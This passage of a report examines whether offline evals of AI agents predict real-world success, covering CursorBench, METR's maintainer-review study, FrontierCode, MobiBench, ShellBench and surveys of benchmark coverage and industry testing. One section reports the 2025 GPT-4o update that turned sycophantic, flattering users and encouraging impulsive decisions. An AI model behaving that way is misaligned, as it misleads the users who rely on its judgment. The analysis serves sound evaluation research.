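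When the models differ greatly, a benchmark that ranks them in the same order as live results is weaker evidence that the benchmark is good. Suppose a company compares five models, three strong and two weak, and any reasonable benchmark can separate the two groups. That leaves only 12 possible orders (six for the strong models times two for the weak ones), so a benchmark that ranked the models within each group at random would still match the live order one time in 12. The match would be stronger evidence if it held for models the company had not seen when it last revised the benchmark.

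The live ranking could also be wrong. Cursor's users can choose their own models, and developers may save their hardest problems for the strongest one. Nate Schmidt, who runs Cursor's evals, told Anthropic that his own team uses cheaper models for routine work and Claude Fable 5 for its hardest problems. Unless Cursor assigned models to users at random or adjusted for the difficulty of their requests, Fable's live results would look worse than they should.

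Cursor's engineers are also not typical users. They build a programming tool, know their code well and work with agents all day. A beginner making a first website, or a bank's programmer maintaining decades-old software, would ask for different things. The match with live measures suggests that this matters less than expected for ranking models, but pass rates on the engineers' tasks could still poorly predict success for either of those users.

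A benchmark built on private code can still be contaminated. Cursor disclosed that Grok 4.5 has an advantage on CursorBench because an earlier copy of Cursor's codebase was accidentally included in its training data. The size of the advantage is unknown.

Cursor sells Composer, a model that competes with the others Cursor tests. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came third on several independent benchmarks, behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but first on CursorBench when all three ran at their default settings. The benchmark may still be fair, since a model trained for Cursor's harness should do better in Cursor, and its users would benefit from that. But nobody outside the company can check whether it is fair, because the tasks are private. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, takes its CursorBench figures from Cursor's own leaderboard. Composer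 lost its lead in version 4.0 of the benchmark, which is some evidence against deliberate favoritism.

### Passing the tests and passing review

An eval can also overestimate success because its grader accepts work that people would reject. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) isolates this effect by changing only who judges the agent's solution. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it adds it to the project.

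METR, a research organization that evaluates AI, recruited four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review five models' solutions to 95 SWE-bench Verified problems from those projects. The maintainers reviewed 265 AI solutions that had passed the benchmark's tests, 31 that had failed, and 47 of the original human solutions, without being told which were which. For each one, they decided whether they would merge it or ask for changes.

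The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human solutions, even though the projects had merged all of them. METR treated this as a measure of how strict and inconsistent reviewers are, and divided the models' merge rates by it. For example, a model whose solutions maintainers would merge 34% of the time gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjustment reduced the average gap between the test pass rate and the merge rate from 34.9 percentage points to 24.2.

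The adjusted figure depends on only 47 human solutions, so the 68% has a standard error of about 7 points. METR's confidence intervals leave out this error, but an error of that size would change the gap by only three or four points. The adjustment also assumes that reviewers are equally strict with human and AI work. They may have recognized some of the human solutions, which would have made the AI ones look worse by comparison.

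Some rejected solutions worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem. The mix of faults differed between models. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 problems and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality. The benchmark scored the two almost equally because it didn't grade quality.

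The maintainers' strictness alone does not explain the models' lower scores. METR repeated the analysis with a lower standard, counting a solution as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being ready to merge. About 85% of the human solutions met this standard, and the models' adjusted scores were still about half their test pass rates.

The tests seldom made the opposite mistake of rejecting a valid solution. METR found this in only one of the 27 problems for which maintainers reviewed solutions that had failed the tests. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found overly strict tests much more often, but it covered only problems that one model had repeatedly failed to solve.

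METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can usually revise after review. Better instructions might also have fixed many style problems. On the other hand, METR made the review easier to pass by deleting leftover debugging files and asking maintainers to ignore missing tests. In a real project, a maintainer might have rejected more solutions at first and then accepted many of them after a round of corrections.

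The gap may also have grown over time. Adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points and the difference shrank to 4.1 points when METR included only the best models of their time. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the study is weak evidence for the size of the gap for today's agents.

METR's study was still an offline test, because nobody merged or used the solutions. In an earlier METR experiment on actual work, AI tools made open-source developers slower. At the time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified problems on their own. METR suggests that the difference between passing tests and satisfying maintainers makes the slowdown slightly less surprising.

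### Turning a maintainer's judgment into a grader

Reviewing every solution by hand is too slow for a team that tests an agent after each change. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tried to automate the review. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for which open-source maintainers wrote the tasks and grading criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task.

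Some criteria are blockers, meaning faults that would stop the maintainer from merging the change. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. The others affect the score but not whether the solution passes. The criteria cover much more than whether the code works:

- The agent's own tests must fail on the original code, which shows that they detect the problem.
- The change must stay within limits on which files it touches and how large it is.
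- A language model checks readability and whether the code follows the project's conventions.

OpenAI found that some tests in SWE-bench Verified were too strict. To avoid this problem, FrontierCode uses a language model to adapt its tests to the agent's names and wording before running them. Task authors also try to pass the tests with a deliberately incomplete solution, then write a valid solution that differs from their own and check that it passes.

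In one FrontierCode task, the agent has to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning, then printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, but the solution failed a blocker because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. A maintainer might well object to this, but someone writing a program for a single weekend might never notice, so a solution that fails on FrontierCode could still work for that user.

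Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made the benchmark harder in October. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code and 67% more files on average than those in version 1.1. The tasks come from more projects and include security fixes and performance improvements. They also have more criteria for thoroughness. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, the agent should fix both.

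| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 points |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 points |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 points |

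The new version separates the eight models much more clearly. The gap between the best and worst grew from 10.7 points to 27.8. It also moved SWE-2 from third place to sixth. Cognition trains the SWE models, so it has a stake in the ranking, but the harder benchmark made its product look worse.

The score gives partial credit to solutions that pass every blocker and none to the rest, so Opus 5.5's 45.5% is not the share of its solutions that pass. Nor is it the share that maintainers would merge, because they wrote the criteria in advance instead of reviewing each solution. Cognition could test how well the criteria match maintainers' judgment by repeating METR's experiment, with maintainers reviewing a sample of solutions without seeing the scores. Even a perfect grader would not match every decision, since METR's reviewers rejected about a third of the human solutions that their own projects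 had accepted.

FrontierCode's tasks are probably more realistic than SWE-bench's in some respects. The requests are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, and agents have to work out requirements that the maintainer would consider obvious. But the tasks come from well-known open-source projects with demanding standards, and the agent can't revise its work in response to comments. The benchmark seems best suited to predicting whether an agent could contribute to such a project unsupervised, so a company whose developers review and correct everything would need a different estimate.

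### Phone agents and the one correct path

Graders for phone agents have often been too strict. Many tests use a series of recorded screens and accept only one action on each. Someone booking a flight could tap "Search Flights", type a destination or open a list of suggested trips. A test that accepts only the first would fail an agent that did either of the others.

In *MobiBench*, Im, Jo and colleagues (2025) kept the recorded screens but had people mark every valid action on each one. Their 508 tasks cover 66 apps and average 8.2 steps, with about three valid actions per step. They found that accepting only one action per step can underestimate an agent's success rate by up to 16.09 percentage points.

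The errors add up quickly over several steps. Suppose an agent always chooses a valid action, and its choice matches the recorded one 90% of the time. It would complete every eight-step task on a real phone but pass 43% of them (0.9⁸) in a test that accepts only the recorded action at each step.

Im and colleagues compare their method, MobiBench, with tests on running apps, which they call online benchmarks. Online benchmarks let an agent take any route, but app updates, advertisements and pop-ups can break them. Neither type of test involves real users. MobiBench agreed with human evaluators 94.72% of the time, which Im and colleagues describe as similar to carefully built online benchmarks. This supports MobiBench's grading, though high agreement is easier to achieve when agents nearly always fail. If an agent succeeded on only 5% of tasks, a grader that marked every attempt as a failure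 would agree with human evaluators 95% of the time.

MobiBench also can't show what happens after an agent leaves the recorded route. If the agent takes a valid alternative, the test marks the step correct, then shows the next screen of the original recording and changes the agent's history to match. On a real phone, the agent would see the results of its own action. It might get lost, or notice a mistake and go back. Recorded screens could make an agent look better or worse than it is, even when the grader accepts every valid action.

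The agent's software affected the success rate far more than the grading did. With the same model, the rate ranged from 4.72% to 42.72% depending on how the agent read the screen, remembered earlier steps and checked its actions.

### When live results mislead

Live measures are proxies too, and they can agree with an offline eval while both are wrong. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began rolling back the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users, confirming their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions.

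OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had looked good in offline evals. The small group of users who received it in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive results. None of the evals it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

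A live experiment can't easily detect this kind of failure if it measures whether users like the answers. Someone with a bad business plan may give a thumbs-up to a reply that calls it brilliant. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and it thought this might have made the problem worse. A team that adjusted its offline eval to match these ratings would have made the eval worse.

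An offline test could have done better than the live experiment here. The team could have asked the model about plans with known flaws and checked whether it pointed them out. Teams still need live results, because they can't write tests for every problem in advance, but those results need to include outcomes that users may not notice or complain about. For example, a user may keep a code change that contains a security flaw, and a measure of how much code users keep would count it as a success.

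Measures of how much work people do with AI can also exaggerate its value. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Developers might have used the extra code for experiments, or testing and review might have limited how much they could release. A company that counted code changes would have seen a much larger improvement than one that counted releases. A company might check its eval against live results like these, although neither figure is an agent's success rate.

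### The "37% gap"

Articles about AI agents often repeat that performance in production is 37% lower than in the lab. The figure comes from *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025), which proposes CLEAR, a framework for evaluating business agents by cost, latency, efficacy, assurance and reliability.

The paper tested six agents on 300 business tasks, and 15 experts assessed how well the CLEAR framework predicted success in production. It did not measure production performance itself. The experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.83 with CLEAR scores and 0.41 with accuracy alone. This suggests that experts care about more than accuracy, which is plausible, but it doesn't show how often the agents would have succeeded for real users.

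The 37% figure is also ambiguous. An agent that passes 90% of its eval tasks would drop to 53% if the fall is in percentage points, or to about 57% if it is relative. Neither would be a sensible correction for an unfamiliar eval. METR found that tests overestimated the share of acceptable solutions by about 24 points, while Im and colleagues found that some phone tests underestimated agents' performance by up to 16 points. Subtracting 37% from those phone agents' scores would make the underestimate worse.

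## Surveys of what benchmarks cover, what people ask for and how teams test

Few agents go through comparisons as detailed as Cursor's or METR's. Surveys cover more of the field in less depth by counting what benchmarks contain, what people use AI for and how companies say they test. They are much more useful for judging mix error than fidelity error, because they show which kinds of work an eval omits or over-represents.

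### Which work benchmarks cover

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 agent benchmarks with the US labor market. It uses O\*NET, a government database that sorts occupations into 23 job families and lists general work activities, 41 of which serve as "skills" in the study. The benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks. To save money, the researchers sampled 10,288 of them, drawing small batches from each benchmark until new tasks added few new categories. GPT-5 then labeled each sampled task with the job families and skills it involved.

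Together the benchmarks cover 13 of the 23 job families and 35 of the 41 skills. But a single task is enough to count a family as covered, and the tasks cluster heavily in computer and mathematical work, which makes up 7.6% of US employment by the researchers' count. Several other families hardly appear, even though most of the work in them is digital.

| Job family | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
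|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Benchmarks cover skills just as unevenly. They concentrate on getting information and working with computers, and rarely test interacting with other people, which most jobs require.

Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern to designers' preference for work that is easy to describe in writing and check automatically. Adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't broaden coverage. WebShop's 12,251 online shopping tasks touch two job families, while GDPval's 220 tasks, written by professionals, touch 11. Making tasks harder doesn't broaden coverage either. Designers have mostly developed benchmarks by adding complexity, but few tasks outside computing, business and office work have more than about six steps.

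The finding about computing is probably robust, but the small percentages are less reliable. Two people checked the labels on 90 tasks and agreed with GPT-5 about 90% of the time. An error rate of about 10% could easily double or halve a share of 0.3%. The shares are also based on sampled tasks, usually no more than 300 per benchmark, so a rarely used benchmark can count as much as SWE-bench.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a label shows only that a task is relevant to a kind of work. For example, a SWE-bench problem counts as software work, but *RealSWE* found that developers seldom write such detailed requests.

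### The economy is not the user base

Matching the labor market is a sensible goal for researchers who want to know which jobs AI can do, but the wrong one for a team forecasting how its own product will perform. A coding assistant's eval doesn't need legal tasks, and a company that sells a legal assistant will find almost nothing useful in these 43 benchmarks.

In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) reports that computer and mathematical work accounts for roughly 30% of the use of its Claude models but 4% of US jobs. Wang and colleagues' higher employment figure presumably comes from a different way of counting, but computing is over-represented in Claude's use by either measure. An eval with 4% programming tasks would reflect the mix of US jobs but contain far too little programming to represent what Claude's users do.

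Users' job titles are also a poor guide to what they ask for. Anthropic surveyed Claude users and linked about 9,700 responses to usage records. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Who chose to answer the survey may partly explain this gap, but Anthropic thinks managers use Claude for tasks other than management. A team that based its eval tasks on its customers' job titles could include far too many management tasks.

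### What people ask for

The June index also classifies what Claude produces in ordinary chats and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general work. The most common outputs are explanations (17% of conversations), documents and reports (15%), and guidance (11%). Code and other technical work account for about a sixth. These figures leave out Claude Code, where programming is more common, so they don't describe all of Anthropic's users.

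Personal use accounts for about 35% of these conversations on weekdays and just under 50% on weekends. Tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Earlier editions of the index relied on samples from a single week. A team that samples a single week of its own logs could build an eval that overrepresents seasonal requests.

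A short list of tasks would not cover most usage either. According to The Decoder, the ten most common tasks made up 19% of Claude.ai traffic in February 2026, down from 24% three months earlier.

People also work differently in different products. The median conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds in chat or Cowork, but the median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt. An eval with one prompt and no further user input would resemble the Claude Code session much more than the chat or Cowork conversation.

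There is less public data on other assistants. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study of consumer ChatGPT use, which found that a growing share of messages were unrelated to work. It also cites Meta's report that people use its Muse agent most often for shopping and frequently connect their email and calendars to it. Few of the coding evals described earlier would be very informative about either product.

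### What usage records leave out

Usage records contain only the work that people bring to an AI. A task may be missing because nobody needs it done or because people assume the AI will do it badly. In Anthropic's survey, respondents often said AI would never have the judgment and awareness of context that their work requires, and some named building trust and managing people. If agents improve at such work, demand for it could appear quickly, and an eval built from old logs would contain no examples of it.

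Comparing usage with how people spend their time can reveal some of this missing work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes such a comparison for scientists. Data analysis made up 33.7% of their Claude sessions and an estimated 27.6% of their working time. But the scientists surveyed rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. An eval based on the sessions alone would give analysis more weight than those scientists do.

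The records also rarely show whether the result was good. Anthropic's classifier found an identifiable output in 93% of conversations, but a report counts as an output even if it is full of errors. In the index's January edition, Anthropic (2026) did include a measure of success, based on asking Claude about anonymized transcripts, but a transcript may not show whether the user later found a mistake.

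### ShellBench and everyday requests

ShellBench tries to turn usage records into a public eval of everyday tasks. It was developed by several partners and the OpenClaw Foundation, which supports an open-source harness for personal agents. Koc and colleagues started with about 10.5 million requests that people had made to personal AI assistants and agreed to share. They grouped similar requests and kept the 250 largest groups. GPT-6.1 Sol then read 100 requests from each group, rejected 17 groups as incoherent and wrote a short scenario for each of the rest.

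Developers built tasks from these scenarios, inventing the files and applications that a user might have. Two people checked each environment, and two senior reviewers had to accept the finished task. A language model grades 90 of the benchmark's 100 tasks against written criteria. The typical request in those 90 has 43 words and comes with 188 files, some of them outdated or contradictory. An agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion.

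Nineteen models made 84,600 attempts in up to five harnesses, and 42.9% of the attempts passed. GPT-6 Astra (62.5%), Claude Fable 5.2 (61.9%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (61.4%) had the highest averages, which are too close to rank with only 100 tasks. The order also depends on how much the models reason. GPT-6.2 Astra came fourth overall but led at the highest reasoning setting with 66.4%.

Across all models, the choice of harness mattered less than the choice of model. Among the five best models it mattered more, with scores typically varying by 9.6 points between harnesses and 7.9 between models.

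These scores do not estimate how often an assistant succeeds for the people who sent the 10.5 million requests, partly because the average gives every task equal weight, however common that type of request is. Weighting each task by the size of its group could reduce this mix error, although rarer requests would still be missing. Reviewers also considered difficulty when choosing tasks. Koc told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, that the team wanted "a good distribution of tasks that gave us good signals". Those aims can conflict, because a representative set needs routine requests that every agent handles, and these do not help distinguish one agent from another.

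The grading also differs from everyday use. In one task, the agent must choose a restaurant that suits a group's budget, schedule and diets, and name the files that settled the budget and timing. Agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts but passed only 220. In 518 attempts, they failed only because they did not name the required files. Without that criterion, the pass rate would have been 87% instead of 26%. The omission was a real mistake because the request asked for the files, but few people planning dinner would ask for them. The requirement would be much more natural in a task about disputed invoices.

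The language model that grades the tasks adds some uncertainty. It agreed with human annotators on 89.9% of 278 criteria, but the researchers did not compare grades for whole tasks. The annotators disagreed with the model on 12 of the 198 criteria it had passed. If such errors were independent, people would fail at least one criterion in about 39% of the attempts that the model passed on all eight of their criteria. The true share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in difficult cases. The annotators also disagreed with the model on 16 of the 80 criteria it had failed, so some failed attempts deserved to pass. Koc (2026) notes in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* that the grader may also explain part of the variation between repeated attempts. GPT-6 Astra passed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts, but 48.8% all three times.

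The grader was GPT-6.1 Sol, which had also helped to select the tasks and was one of the top three models. The benchmark may therefore favor it, and regrading a sample with another company's model would be a simple check.

In ShellBench, 11.2% of the attempts that met every correctness criterion failed a safety criterion. This measures how often agents missed a requirement, not how often they would cause harm. For example, the safety criterion agents failed most often in the tasks chosen for public release required their plan to account for a child's school pickup, and an answer that never mentioned the pickup failed.

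### How teams say they test

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked companies how they test agents, surveying 306 people who build them and interviewing 20 teams between April and November 2025. Their main results cover the 86 survey respondents whose agents were in production or a pilot.

Human review was the most common way to evaluate an agent, used by 74% of those who answered, while 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. Many combined methods. Every question was optional and only 31 people answered this one, so the 74% represents 23 people and has a standard error of about 8 points.

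Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed had no benchmark (a set of tasks with expected results). They relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring in production. The other five had built their own, four of them from existing material such as logs and support tickets.

The teams gave practical reasons for working without benchmarks. In regulated fields, public data are scarce, and experts may need months to collect and label examples. One company customizes its voice agent so heavily for each client that no single benchmark would fit. Feedback on an agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval comes late, when a claim loses money or a patient has to wait.

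Human review in this survey often means that someone checks the agent's work before it takes effect. 68% of the surveyed agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. In one company, the agent suggests how to fix a system and an engineer decides whether to do it. An eval that runs such an agent alone may underestimate how often the engineer and agent succeed together, and may miss cases in which a tired engineer approves a bad suggestion.

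Pan and colleagues recruited survey respondents through a Berkeley conference, an online course, a meetup and professional networks. Some companies' policies did not allow interviews. The researchers recommend treating the results as evidence of how practitioners work, not as precise estimates of how common each practice is.

The survey also can't show which practices lead to success. Fifteen teams reached production or a pilot without a benchmark, but the 20 interviews include no abandoned projects, and the teams that failed may have had either fewer benchmarks or more. To find out, researchers would have to record how teams test before release and then measure how their agents perform for users.

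Newer evidence is limited. The company survey in *AlphaEval* is smaller and asked different questions. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) suggests that reviewing everything agents produce is becoming impractical, at least at an AI company. By August, interactive agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produced.

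Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed reduced expert review by having a language model rate its confidence in each response. Experts check the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the rest. The team can also use these checks to estimate production success if it weights the results. Suppose the model marks 200 of 1,000 responses as low-confidence, and experts find 120 of them correct. They also check 40 of the other 800 and find 38 correct. Of the responses they checked, 66% were correct, but each of those 40 represents 20 responses, so the estimate for all 1,000 is 88%.
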